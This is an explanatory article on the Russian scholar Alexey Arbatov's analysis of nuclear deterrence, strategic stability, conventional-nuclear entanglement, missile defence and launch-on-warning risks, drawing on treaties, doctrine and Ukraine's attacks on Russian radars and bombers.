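# Alexey Arbatov on artificial intelligence, new weapons and nuclear arms control

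## Arbatov's career and his account of strategic stability

Alexey Arbatov (born 1951) is a Russian scholar of arms control. He works at the Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO) of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and he served in the Russian parliament for about ten years. He argues that new weapons and automated command systems make an unintended nuclear war between Russia and the United States more likely, but that negotiated limits can still contain most of them. He has published mostly on missiles, warheads, radars and treaties, and little on artificial intelligence.

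### Career

Arbatov studied at MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains diplomats. In 1976 he defended a thesis on American nuclear policy in the 1960s and joined IMEMO. He was in the Soviet delegation to the talks on START I, the 1991 treaty that began deep cuts in long-range nuclear weapons. *Alexei Arbatov*, from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, dates his part in those talks to 1990.

From 1994 to 2003 Arbatov sat in the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, for the liberal party Yabloko, and from 1995 he was deputy chairman of the Duma's defence committee. He was also a vice chairman of Yabloko and chaired the nonproliferation programme at the Carnegie Moscow Center, then the Russian branch of an American think tank, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Alexey Arbatov*. He remained a scholar in residence at the center until 2017, according to *Alexey Arbatov* by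 the Swedish publisher Bokförlaget Stolpe.

Arbatov became head of IMEMO's Center for International Security in 1994, according to the PIR Center's *Arbatov, Alexey G*, or in 1997, according to the Luxembourg Forum's *Arbatov Alexey*. He still held the post on 1 July 2026, when the news agency Interfax interviewed him in that role.

### Deterrence and the 1990 statement

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. In *Nuclear Deterrence* (2019), Arbatov recounts that the idea developed after the bomb. American planners at first treated nuclear weapons as a more powerful means of fighting a war. Their first integrated war plan, SIOP-62, called for dropping 4,700 bombs on the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and the Pentagon expected 800 million casualties. Washington began to see the weapons as mainly political only when Soviet bombers and missiles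 could reach American territory. Official Soviet doctrine condemned deterrence as imperialist aggression, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov was the first in the Soviet Union to endorse it in public, according to Arbatov's article on Sakharov's ideas, *Идеи академика А.Д. Сахарова и стратегическая стабильность* (2021).

Arbatov accepts deterrence but argues that, without treaties, it feeds an endless arms race and can itself start the war it is meant to prevent. A threat to retaliate needs real weapons and plans for using them, and engineers design a missile to destroy certain targets under certain conditions, not for "deterrence" in general. The other side then sees a capability to attack and responds to it. So Arbatov cares less about whether two states deter each other than about how safely they do it, which he calls strategic stability.

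Arbatov takes his definition of strategic stability from a joint statement that the Soviet Union and the United States issued on 1 June 1990. He interprets this as a relationship in which neither side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. The definition reflects the fear of a disarming strike, a first strike meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used. If such a strike could succeed, a government in a crisis might launch one, or might launch its weapons early for fear of suffering one. Neither side gains anything by striking first when a disarming strike cannot succeed, even in a bitter dispute.

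The statement sets three goals for future treaties, and Arbatov explains the military purpose of each. Governments should treat offensive and defensive arms together, so that missile defences cannot stop the other side's retaliation. They should put fewer warheads on each missile, because a missile with many warheads is a tempting target and can hit several enemy missiles at once. They should also give priority to forces that can survive an attack, mainly submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers.

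The full text, held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990), supports the substance of Arbatov's summary but is less precise. It does not formally define strategic stability. The two governments set it as an objective and listed the removal of first-strike incentives among the ways to reach it. On missile defence they promised only "an appropriate relationship between strategic offenses and defenses" and did not specify what would be appropriate, an omission that matters a good deal for the later quarrel. Arbatov calls the concept a legal norm, which seems strong for a declaration about future talks. He is also judging something he helped to negotiate, and he writes that the concept was perhaps more revolutionary than those who devised it, himself included, understood.

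### What the treaties achieved

The first strategic arms agreements, in the 1970s, were based on parity, the principle that the two sides should have roughly equal forces. Equal forces can still be dangerous if each side could destroy the other's by striking first. Arbatov argues that from START I onwards, negotiators worked from the more demanding principle of stability.

By his count in 2019, the treaties had cut the permitted number of strategic warheads about sixfold, the number of deployed missiles and bombers almost threefold, and total explosive power about thirtyfold. The average number of warheads per missile or bomber fell from five to two. The share of the two arsenals with a good chance of surviving an attack rose from 30–40% to 60–70%.

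In 2021 Arbatov put the warhead cut at sevenfold, and both that figure and the sixfold one depend on how the treaties count warheads. The 2010 New START treaty, which expired in February 2026 (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026), allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. It counted a bomber as one warhead even if it could carry a dozen or more. Arbatov estimates that the total was closer to 2,000 per side under the older START I rules. If his sixfold cut rests on the 1,550 ceiling, the real cut was nearer fivefold. The survivable share of 60–70% covers all missiles on submarines and mobile launchers and leaves out bombers. But some of those submarines are in port at any given moment, and some of the launchers are in light shelters, where Arbatov himself considers them vulnerable. So 60–70% is closer to an upper limit on the share that would survive a surprise attack than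 to an estimate of it.

He puts more weight on another result. Models of a nuclear exchange, which Arbatov credits to a chapter by his frequent co-editor Vladimir Dvorkin, suggest that under realistic conditions an attacker could destroy no more than half of the other side's forces, and would use up 20% more weapons than it destroyed. The New START ceiling makes a convenient illustration:

- Each side starts with 1,550 warheads.
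- The attacker destroys half of the other side's force, which is 775 warheads.
- To do so it spends 20% more than that, or 930 warheads.
- The attacker has 620 warheads left, and the victim has 775.

The attacker has disarmed itself more than its enemy. The outcome depends on *c*, the number of warheads the attacker uses for each one it destroys. If both sides start with *N* warheads and the attacker destroys a share *f* of the victim's force, the attacker keeps *N*(1 − *cf*) and the victim keeps *N*(1 − *f*). The attacker therefore ends up with fewer warheads than the victim whenever *c* is greater than 1.

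This also shows why the 1990 statement put such stress on the number of warheads per missile. Suppose each side kept its warheads in silos, on missiles carrying ten apiece, and an attacker needed two warheads to destroy a silo. The number of warheads used to destroy each enemy warhead would fall to 0.2. The attacker could then destroy 775 warheads with only 155, and would have 1,395 left against the other side's 775. Arsenals of the same size can therefore be safe or dangerous, depending on how many warheads each missile carries and how the missiles are based.

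### "Mad Momentum Redux?"

On this arithmetic, nuclear war ought to have become less likely since 1990. Arbatov thinks it has become much more likely than it was in the late 1980s. He set out his explanation in *Mad Momentum Redux?* (2019), which he published as sole author in the journal *Survival*. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences later reprinted the essay, with updates, in a joint publication with the American security scholar Steven E. Miller, so the later text goes under both names: Miller and Arbatov, *Mad Momentum Redux?*

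The title comes from Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary from 1961 to 1968. In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, he said that new nuclear weapons have a "mad momentum". If a weapon works well, he said, many people press the government to buy far more of it than prudence requires. He also described an action-reaction cycle, in which each side builds weapons in response to what the other might build, and admitted that the United States would have needed a smaller force if it had known more about Soviet plans.

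The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called war the continuation of politics by other means. Arbatov suggests that nuclear war would be the continuation of the technical characteristics of weapons, because these shape the plans that leaders would have to follow in a crisis. One of his examples is launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. He argues that Russia relies on it largely because its heaviest missiles sit in fixed silos that an enemy could hit.

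Much of the essay is a history of advantages that later worked against the side that gained them. In the mid-1960s the United States began to develop missiles with several separately aimed warheads, to overwhelm a missile defence that the Soviet Union might build. By 1969 the two sides were discussing strict limits on such defences, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty imposed them, which removed the reason for the new missiles. The United States deployed them anyway, from 1970, to get ahead in warheads. The Soviet Union soon followed with four such systems, and by the end of the decade Americans were alarmed that their own silos were vulnerable.

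The Soviet Union did much the same to itself with the SS-20, a mobile medium-range missile with three warheads. It began deploying the missile in 1976 and had 405 in place by 1987. NATO responded by planning to deploy 108 Pershing-2 ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Europe, and the first arrived in 1983. The SS-20s could not reach the United States, but as Moscow saw it, the Pershings could destroy Soviet command bunkers after a flight of about seven minutes. Mikhail Gorbachev removed the threat through the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles under the treaty, about 1,000 more than the United States.

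These cases strongly support the action-reaction half of McNamara's argument. They are weaker evidence that technology itself determined events, because in both countries new weapons made a buildup possible but people pursued it for their own reasons. American officials wanted a lead in warheads, and Arbatov attributes the excess of SS-20s to the lack of rational civilian control over the Soviet military-industrial complex.

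In their essay, Miller and Arbatov say the arms control crisis is at its core a failure of the political elites on both sides, not a result of technical complexity or world disorder. They say today's leaders inherited the treaties "for free" and have only a vague idea of what the world was like without them. Arbatov thinks many people were wrong to conclude in the 1990s, when war between the great powers seemed close to impossible, that arms control had lost its purpose. Two states can stop being enemies long before they become allies, and he thinks treaties are most useful in between. He dates arms control's loss of momentum to 1997. He considers New START a hasty stopgap with relaxed counting rules that did nothing about new kinds of weapons.

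Arms control became harder as power spread to more states. It had developed between two superpowers with roughly equal forces. The other seven nuclear states declined to join, arguing that Russia and the United States still held 90% of the world's nuclear weapons. Arbatov faults Moscow and Washington for never working out fair principles for a wider treaty or a sensible order in which others could join it.

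Technology has weakened three distinctions on which the old treaties depended. The first, between nuclear and conventional weapons, has faded as accurate conventional missiles have become able to strike nuclear forces. Arbatov and others call this mixing entanglement. The second, between global and regional weapons, was never very firm. The INF Treaty bound only two countries while others in Asia built the missiles it banned. Russian officials complained about this first, and in 2018 Washington made the same argument about China. The third, between offence and defence, has caused trouble the longest, mainly because of missile defence.

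### Missile defence

In June 1967, at a meeting in Glassboro, New Jersey, McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences could provoke an arms race. He reasoned that a state which can block retaliation can attack safely, so its rival will build more missiles to get through. Kosygin replied indignantly that defence is moral and offence immoral. Moscow accepted McNamara's argument within two years and held to it for the next half-century. Washington later adopted Kosygin's view. Arbatov tells the story to show that governments usually call a weapon destabilising when the other side is ahead in it.

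McNamara distinguished missile defences that protect cities from the main rival's retaliation, which help an attacker, from those that protect missile bases or guard against a third country with a few missiles, which do not. The American programme that began in 2007, with parts in Europe and the Pacific, made the two hard to tell apart. Washington said the programme was aimed at Iran and North Korea, but refused to build the system jointly with Russia or to accept binding limits on it. Russia also cannot distinguish the American launchers in Romania and Poland, which hold defensive interceptors, from the ship launchers that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles.

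Even so, Arbatov does not fully accept Moscow's objections. Some senior Russian military and industry figures have said that the American system can do almost nothing against Russia's strategic missiles, which are too numerous, too survivable and too well equipped with devices for getting past defences. Many specialists in both countries agree. Russia's leaders have continued to insist that the system undermines deterrence, but Miller and Arbatov call such claims "to a significant degree politically motivated". They add that an open-ended programme with no agreed limits could still raise legitimate concerns.

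Arbatov judges Russia's response the same way. President Vladimir Putin presented Avangard as a way through American defences. It is a hypersonic glider that is boosted by a rocket and then manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere. Arbatov finds it impressive engineering but "obviously excessive" for that purpose. Russia would need it only if the United States could stop about 1,500 ballistic missile warheads, or at least the few hundred that might survive a first strike, which he rules out for the foreseeable future. Meanwhile, the United States has sped up its own hypersonic programme.

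He repeated the case against missile defence in the 2026 interview, Interfax's *Академик Арбатов*. A defence that stops 90% of an attack would be superb in conventional war and is almost unattainable, but it would still let through 100 of 1,000 nuclear warheads, enough in his view to destroy any country. In the illustration above, such a defence would let about 78 of the victim's 775 surviving warheads reach the attacker. This suggests that the difference between 620 and 775 matters less than it first appears, because either remainder would be catastrophic for the country it hit.

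Arbatov also told Interfax that a space-based missile shield of the kind President Donald Trump has promised is fundamentally impossible. Satellites low enough to be useful cannot stay over one place, so keeping enough of them within reach of a missile field at all times would take an enormous number. This is a strong argument about numbers and cost, but it doesn't prove that a shield is impossible, and Arbatov concedes that launches are getting cheaper.

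Arbatov criticises American policy most harshly for the decision to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002. As amended in 1974, the treaty allowed each side 100 interceptors. In 2020, the United States had 44 in Alaska and California and planned to have 64 by 2023. Arbatov concludes that minor amendments would have permitted everything the United States went on to build. He probably understates the changes needed, since the treaty also forbade a defence of the whole national territory, which is the purpose of the interceptors in Alaska and California. But the numbers support his narrower point that the United States gave up a limit it had not come close to reaching. After New START, the absence of that limit became Russia's main objection to further talks on strategic weapons.

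## How conventional strikes could start a nuclear war

Arbatov's case for the old treaties concerns a planned attack. He argues that neither Russia nor the United States could gain by striking first. In 2017 he and two colleagues accepted this, but argued that a conventional conflict could also grow into a nuclear war that neither government intended. His co-authors were Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general at IMEMO, and Petr Topychkanov of the Carnegie Moscow Center. Their chapter on Russian views appeared in *Entanglement* (2017), by Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, which also contains a Chinese chapter and an American reply. Arbatov may not be the source of every claim in the co-written chapter, but he repeated its main points in his own lecture, *Entanglement* (2018).

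### A war that nobody chose

Arbatov and his co-authors describe escalation as a chain of military actions and reactions in which each side believes it is defending itself, even while it attacks, and sees the other as the aggressor. They think luck saved the world at several points in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that the Suez and Berlin crises and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 also carried some risk of nuclear war.

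They complain that Russian strategists largely ignore this danger, and name Russia's 2016 foreign policy concept as one of the few official texts that mention unintended escalation. Most of these strategists have absorbed Clausewitz's idea that war is a tool of policy, so they assume any decision to use nuclear weapons would be rational. They reason that no rational leader would start a war that would devastate his own country, and conclude that such a war is extremely unlikely.

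In his lecture, Arbatov proposed expanding the 1990 account of strategic stability to include removing incentives for any first use of nuclear weapons, as well as for a disarming first strike. A government that has nothing to gain from a disarming strike may still be tempted to fire one or two nuclear weapons when it is losing a conventional war.

### Air-space war

Much of the Carnegie chapter concerns a Russian idea called "air-space war". Russian military writers imagine the United States and NATO attacking targets all over Russia from the air and through space, and Russia fighting back with a combined system of air defence, missile defence and anti-satellite weapons. Under the 2014 Military Doctrine, warning the president of an "air-space attack" is among the armed forces' most important tasks. In 2015 Russia merged its air force and its air-space defence force into the new Air-Space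 Forces.

The authors point out that nobody has properly defined the threat. Ballistic missiles fly through space, unlike aircraft and cruise missiles, but they have threatened Russia for more than sixty years, and no defence can stop a massive attack with them. Weapons that strike the ground from orbit do not exist.

Their more serious criticism is that the theorists never say whether the war would be nuclear or conventional. In a nuclear war, the Air-Space Forces could do little except give warning. In a conventional war, NATO would keep attacking Russia's nuclear forces and their command systems for days or weeks. The authors find it hard to imagine that this would not soon lead to a nuclear exchange.

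Russia nevertheless planned to spend heavily on the idea. When the government announced its armaments plan to 2020 in 2011, air-space defence was the largest item, at about 20% of the total, or 3.4 trillion rubles ($106 billion at the time). The plan included 28 regiments of S-400 air-defence missiles, 38 battalions of the newer S-500 and up to 3,000 interceptors, for which Russia built three factories. The authors think the end of the Cold War had left the military and the arms industry without a worthy opponent, and that American and NATO operations in Yugoslavia and Iraq gave them a new one. This is plausible, and close to McNamara's "mad momentum", but the authors offer no direct evidence of these motives.

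Even this programme could not protect the whole country. Sergei Sukhanov, the general designer of Vympel, a company that develops strategic defence systems, argued in a 2010 article that Russia could not rule out a campaign like the one against Yugoslavia, and that defeating it in the air would require highly effective defences everywhere. Since Russia could not build them, he wrote, it should deter such a campaign with a nuclear operation "at a scale that would avoid escalation" but would still make the enemy stop.

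The authors report that this logic is widely accepted in Russia, but they consider it dangerous because it works only if Washington responds to a nuclear explosion with restraint, and Moscow cannot know in advance whether it will. They also judge that the United States had neither the technology nor the plans for a conventional air-space war against Russia.

### What conventional missiles can destroy

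Dmitry Rogozin, then a deputy prime minister, said in 2013 that accurate conventional weapons could destroy 90% of Russia's strategic forces within hours. The authors doubt it, because the targets differ so much:

- **Soft targets** include early-warning radars, submarines in port, bombers at airfields, light shelters for mobile missiles and command posts near the surface. Conventional missiles with enough range and good targeting could disable them fairly easily.
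- **Hard targets** are missile silos and deeply buried command posts. Conventional missiles would probably fail against most of these, and some of the command posts could survive even a direct nuclear hit.

For silos, the authors cite a Russian calculation about Tatishchevo, a missile field with about 90 silos within reach of cruise missiles launched from the Black Sea. If half of the missiles land within 5 metres of their target, an attacker needs 14 for a 95% chance of hitting one silo. If half land within 8 metres, the attacker needs 35 per silo, or 3,150 for the whole field. That is half of the 6,300 Tomahawk cruise missiles that, by unconfirmed reports, the United States could have deployed by 2020. Even then, four or five of the 90 silos would survive on average.

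These figures fit a standard formula. If *d* is the accuracy in metres and *R* is the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo, the chance that *n* missiles all fail is 2^(−*nR*²/*d*²). Setting this at 5% gives *n* = 4.3*d*²/*R*². Both published figures imply that *R* is about 2.8 metres, so a missile has to land almost on top of the silo. The number of missiles needed depends heavily on accuracy. At 3 metres, the attacker would need only 5 missiles per silo, or 450 for the field.

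Better guidance could therefore undermine this part of the argument, but other obstacles would remain. Cruise missiles take two hours or more to reach their targets, and those launched from different points would arrive at different times, so Russia could fire some of its own missiles before they were hit. The attacker would also have to check the damage and strike again, and could not hide its preparations.

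The authors worry more about the soft targets, because NATO could destroy some of them without meaning to attack Russia's nuclear forces. Russia keeps strategic submarines and bombers at the same bases as ordinary ships and aircraft. The authors say it does this for economic and administrative reasons, not to shield its conventional forces behind its nuclear ones.

Dual-purpose weapons, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, increase the risk. They include the ground-launched Iskander missile, the sea-launched Kalibr and several kinds of bomber. A bomber might fly conventional missions one day and patrol with nuclear weapons the next to avoid being attacked on the ground. An enemy who shot it down might not know which it was doing. The authors expect entanglement to arise first among tactical, or short-range, nuclear weapons, because these share bases and launchers with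 conventional forces.

### From a regional clash to a nuclear decision

Satellites create a similar problem. NATO's precision weapons depend on them for reconnaissance, navigation and communications, and Russian military writers see this dependence as a weakness to exploit. But some of the same satellites relay orders to missile submarines and nuclear bombers.

The authors think both sides would probably try to spare the satellites that detect missile launches. But these satellites share high orbits with communications satellites, so an attack on one kind could destroy the other by mistake. In 2017, Russia had only two working early-warning satellites of its new type, and it relies on launch on warning more than the United States does.

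Losing such satellites could lead Moscow to begin the launch sequence. Under the standard procedures the authors describe, Russia would probably not fire until its ground radars had confirmed an attack or an enemy had destroyed the radars. If an enemy bombed a radar for purely conventional reasons, Russia could therefore treat the strike as the missing confirmation.

The authors describe the links in this chain separately. The following sequence joins them into one invented example, as an illustration:

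1. Russian and NATO forces clash in the Baltic region, and each government believes that it is defending itself.
2. NATO bombs a Russian base to stop attacks by the ships and aircraft there. The bombs also destroy a strategic submarine in port.
3. Each side attacks the other's communications satellites. Both put their nuclear forces on high alert.
4. One of these attacks destroys a Russian early-warning satellite by mistake. Moscow begins to prepare its missiles for launch.
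5. NATO destroys a radar that is helping Russia's air defences. Russian officers can no longer use it to check whether nuclear missiles are coming.
6. Russia's president has minutes to decide whether to wait, to launch the silo-based missiles, or to order a limited nuclear strike in the hope of stopping the war.

Someone still decides to use nuclear weapons, so the war is unintended only in the sense that nobody wanted it when the fighting began. This narrows the authors' disagreement with the Russian strategists, since a leader who wrongly believes that his missiles are about to be destroyed may be acting rationally on bad information. Much depends on how readily leaders would mistake conventional losses for the start of a disarming strike. The evidence comes mainly from published doctrine, official speeches and military journals, and secret war plans may differ.

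They recommend that leaders in both capitals learn about these dangers before a crisis. They also propose limits on hypersonic gliders and anti-satellite weapons tests, and want each side to give notice before it moves unusual numbers of ships, submarines or aircraft with cruise missiles within range of the other's strategic targets. If agreements eased Russia's fears, its Air-Space Forces could prepare for smaller attacks by other states or terrorists. The authors think Moscow and Washington could cooperate on this task.

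### The Chinese chapter and Acton's reply

Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who wrote the Chinese chapter, interviewed Chinese experts and found that few had thought much about unintended escalation. Some favoured destroying American early-warning satellites in a war over Taiwan to weaken missile defences in the region, and expected Washington to see that the attack had a limited purpose. Zhao and Li warn that Washington might mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike.

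China, like Russia, mixes nuclear and conventional forces mainly for convenience. But Chinese experts have begun to see a benefit, because an enemy may hesitate to bomb conventional missiles that stand near nuclear ones. That makes China reluctant to separate the two kinds of forces.

Zhao and Li still consider the danger somewhat smaller than many foreigners believe. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and a group of top leaders probably controls any launch. But the promise would calm a crisis only if Washington believed it, and many Western analysts do not. The two chapters also differ on cyber attacks. Chinese analysts worry about intrusions into nuclear command systems. The Russian authors think the isolated systems that control strategic forces are probably safe, but they admit that secrecy rules out firm conclusions.

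James Acton, the American nuclear policy scholar who edited the volume, argues in his reply that complacency makes unintended escalation more likely. Leaders who consider it improbable do less to prevent it in peacetime, and in wartime they are quicker to assume the worst about an ambiguous event. He thinks the Russian authors' proposals are worth studying but that the prospects for agreements are bleak. He would start with steps that each government can take alone, such as weighing the risk of escalation when it buys weapons and draws up war plans. This advice seems more practical because it requires no trust between the governments.

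### The evidence from Ukraine

In *The Ukrainian crisis and strategic stability* (2022), written in the first months of the war, Arbatov called escalation to nuclear war the worst possible outcome, but he concentrated on deliberate threats. Russian doctrine allowed a nuclear response to conventional aggression that threatened the state's existence. On 24 February 2022, Putin threatened unprecedented consequences for anyone who interfered in Ukraine. Arbatov observed that this threat went beyond the doctrine, because it concerned a Russian operation in another country.

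He also discussed a clause in Russia's 2020 nuclear policy that allows nuclear use if an enemy acts against critical sites in a way that would disrupt nuclear retaliation. He thought the clause probably referred to cyber and similar attacks on command systems. In May 2024, Ukraine attacked part of Russia's warning system with drones.

Liang (2024) reports in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* that Ukrainian drones damaged at least one radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, and also attacked a site at Orsk, about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-held territory. A Ukrainian source said that the radars monitored Ukrainian forces. Washington disputed this and complained to Kyiv. Rogozin, by then a senator, speculated that the United States had known of the attacks or even directed them, the kind of suspicion that the 2017 authors feared.

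In the commentary *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (2024), Acton opposed giving Ukraine more freedom to fire American weapons into Russia. He called the Armavir radar "entangled" because it could probably detect both American nuclear missiles and some conventional missiles fired at Crimea. He judged that Ukraine had gained little from attacking the radar and had raised the risk of nuclear use, though he still thought such use unlikely.

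On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian agents launched drones from trucks parked near Russian bomber bases. *Ukraińskie ataki na bazy bombowców strategicznych w Rosji* (Lorenz and Piotrowski, 2025) reports that the bases included Belaya, 4,300 km from Ukraine, and that Ukraine's general staff later estimated that the raid had destroyed 11 bombers. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* notes that Russia had used its strategic bombers in conventional strikes on Ukraine. Ukraine therefore had an ordinary military reason to attack aircraft that also belong to Russia's nuclear force.

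The official Russian response was mild. B92's *Russia spoke up about the Operation "Spider's Web"* (2025) quotes Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov as saying that Russia's nuclear deterrent had suffered no significant damage. Some military bloggers were much angrier, and at least one called for nuclear strikes, according to GMF's *Caught in the Spider's Web*.

These attacks strongly support the paper's claims about targets. Soft targets proved vulnerable even to drones, and Ukraine attacked nuclear forces during a conventional war. The attacks lend less support to the claim that strikes on such targets in a regional war between Russia and NATO "would most likely cause rapid escalation to a nuclear war". If each of the three attacks, on Armavir, Orsk and the bombers, had carried a 60% chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one would have been only about 6%. If each had carried a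 2% chance, it would have been about 94%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore evidence that such attacks don't usually cause one, but it doesn't show that they are safe.

Ukraine's attacks on Russian bombers don't show what would happen in a war with NATO. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have followed the attacks with a disarming strike, whereas the United States could at least appear to be preparing one. American restraint may also have helped prevent escalation. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, says in Meduza's *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025) that Washington probably hinted to Ukraine to be careful with certain targets. Some targets are also more sensitive than bombers. Hoffmann argues in *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* that Russia would see an attack on a missile submarine in port as crossing a significant threshold.

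Two weeks before the Armavir attack, Arbatov warned in an interview with Anufriev (2024), *Past treaties have fulfilled their purpose*, that conventional or cyber weapons could attack missile warning systems. He said Russia and the West were almost on the brink of direct confrontation, yet he credited the treaties with the fact that nobody worried about a strategic nuclear strike. He worried about tactical nuclear weapons, which no binding treaty has ever covered.

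This fits the 2017 chapter's view that entanglement would most likely begin with tactical weapons. It is harder to reconcile with his 2019 claim that nuclear war had become much more likely than in the late 1980s, unless most of the added risk comes from conflicts that begin below the strategic level. Russian law also limits what he can publish about the war. He explained in the 2022 article that it threatened criminal punishment for using anything but official Russian information about the war.

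## Launch on warning, automation and artificial intelligence

Russia plans to launch on warning, so if a war with NATO reached its nuclear forces, the Russian president would have only minutes to decide whether to fire its missiles. In his March 2019 article on nuclear deterrence, Arbatov attributes this plan to the way Russia bases its missiles.

An American nuclear strike could destroy Russian missiles in silos, submarines in port and bombers on airfields. Submarines at sea and mobile missiles on patrol could survive, so Russia could still retaliate after the attack. But Russian military doctrine calls for inflicting an "assigned level of damage" on an aggressor, and Arbatov infers that planners think the surviving weapons would inflict less than that. They also want to use the heaviest missiles, the SS-18 and its successor, the Sarmat. These liquid-fuelled missiles cannot be mobile, so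 they are kept in silos, and Russia must fire them before the enemy's warheads arrive or lose most of them.

Arbatov concludes that the president would have little left to decide. Engineers and war planners would have made the choice years earlier, when they decided how strong to build the silos and which missiles to put in them.

Arbatov's own figures suggest that Russia doesn't need to take this risk. In *Nuclear Metamorphoses* (2023), published in English by the Russian International Affairs Council, he roughly estimates that 700 to 800 Russian warheads would survive a first strike, about 60% of what Russia could fire by launching on warning. By his count, the United States has 10 cities with more than a million people and 270 with more than 100,000, so the surviving warheads alone would be enough for more than two per city. Launching on warning would add about 500, but the president would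 have to decide before any warhead had landed. The estimate assumes Russia has already put its forces on full alert, and fewer warheads would survive a surprise attack. Arbatov wants both countries to give up launch on warning together.

The Russian name for the plan, *otvetno-vstrechny udar*, has caused some confusion. In the 2024 interview, Anufriev asked Arbatov about a claim that Soviet planners meant to wait until some enemy warheads had landed. Waiting would guard against false alarms, because a sensor error causes no explosions. Arbatov instead explained the term by geography, saying that enemy warheads would hit Russia's northern bases before all the other missiles could launch. On his account, the order to launch still depends on the warning system working perfectly.

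### How a warning could be wrong

Arbatov lists several ways in which launch on warning could start a war by mistake:

- Satellites or radars could report an attack that is not happening. A Soviet satellite did this in 1983, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov correctly judged it to be a false alarm.
- Someone on the American side could launch missiles without authority. Russia would detect a real launch and might not learn in time that Washington had not ordered it.
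- Moscow could misread American actions, especially if a local war was already escalating.
- A cyber attack could disable the warning system or make it report a false attack.
- A third country could fire a nuclear missile from a submarine without revealing itself. Arbatov expects this danger to grow as more states put nuclear missiles to sea.

Arbatov does not estimate how likely these scenarios are, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. False alarms have happened. An anonymous attack is more speculative, and one or two missiles from an unknown submarine would not look much like a disarming strike. Arbatov himself suggests in *A New Era of Arms Control* (2019) that cyber attacks might hurt an attacker more than a defender, because a disarming strike needs much better coordination than retaliation. An attack on warning satellites, however, could hurt the defender more.

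Arbatov also thinks Russia rehearses the decision under unrealistic conditions. In exercises, the sensors work and senior officials sit in safe command posts with good communications. In a real war, they might receive contradictory reports while expecting to die within minutes.

How much a leader should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. As an invented example, suppose that satellites detect 99% of real attacks and have a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm on any given day. If *p* is the chance of an attack that day, the chance that an alarm is real is 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*)).

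In quiet times, *p* might be one in a million, and an alarm would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. In a severe crisis, *p* might be 1%, and the same alarm would have a 91% chance of being real. About one in eleven crisis alarms would still be false, and a president who had resolved to launch on warning would start a nuclear war in response to a false alarm.

Ground radars provide a second check. Suppose they also detect 99% of attacks and rarely raise false alarms. If they detect nothing when the missiles should be in view, the chance that the crisis alarm is real falls from 91% to about 9%.

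### Gliders and short-flight missiles

Hypersonic gliders would make that second check much less useful. Satellites can detect the rocket that launches a glider, but the glider then flies lower than a ballistic warhead. In *Вооружения и дипломатия* (2020), an article in the journal of the Russian Academy of Sciences, Arbatov writes that radars would pick it up only three or four minutes before impact. Until then, radar could neither confirm nor rule out an attack. A president who wanted to launch before the gliders hit would have to rely on the satellites alone, and Arbatov notes that these sometimes give false alarms.

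In the same article, Arbatov is sceptical that conventional gliders could change the strategic balance much. He doubts that they would be accurate enough to destroy silos or able to hit mobile missiles, and he is unsure that any country would buy the many hundreds it would need. These doubts weaken but don't refute his warning about false alarms. A small number of gliders could confuse Russia's warning system but could not disarm the country, so its leaders could risk waiting. The danger becomes serious if there are many gliders, or if they threaten the command posts that would order retaliation.

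Medium-range missiles in Europe would leave even less time than existing intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, which take 15 to 30 minutes to reach their targets. After the United States announced that it would leave the INF Treaty, Arbatov warned that new American missiles in Europe could arrive before Russia had time to launch on warning. He cites Viktor Esin, a Russian colonel general, who said in 2018 that Russia would then have to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive strike, attacking first in the belief that the enemy is about to attack.

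Arbatov does not recommend a pre-emptive strike. It would do more damage to the United States than retaliation would, he writes, but the American reply would still be fatal for Russia. If Washington adopted the same doctrine, each side would have a reason to rush to strike first in any crisis. By his figures, Russia could instead wait and retaliate with the 700 to 800 warheads that survived. That option fails only if the first missiles prevent anyone from giving the order, so the pressure for pre-emption comes more from the vulnerability of Russia's command system than from the vulnerability of its silos.

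### Limited nuclear strikes

Arbatov also criticises the idea of using a limited nuclear strike to stop a losing war. American planners have worked on such options since the early 1970s. The Soviet Union rejected the idea and threatened a massive response. But in 2003 a Russian defence ministry document referred to the "de-escalation of aggression" by threatening or carrying out conventional or nuclear strikes of varying intensity.

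Later Russian doctrine dropped that language without ruling out such strikes. Arbatov quotes a 2016 article in which Russian military specialists argued for a limited first strike to "sober up an aggressor", followed by heavier ones if it failed. In 2018 the Pentagon said Russia wrongly saw an advantage in such threats, and announced low-yield warheads for submarine missiles in response. Arbatov objects to both countries' ideas because they make a clash between them more likely to become nuclear.

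In *Nuclear Metamorphoses*, Arbatov explains why the idea of a limited nuclear strike has become more attractive as the strategic balance has become more stable. Its supporters assume that an enemy would not answer a small nuclear strike with a large one, since that would be suicidal. Arbatov objects that escalation would not end with the first strike, and he expects it to lead quickly to a massive exchange. No country has used a nuclear weapon against another nuclear power, so neither he nor his opponents can test this prediction.

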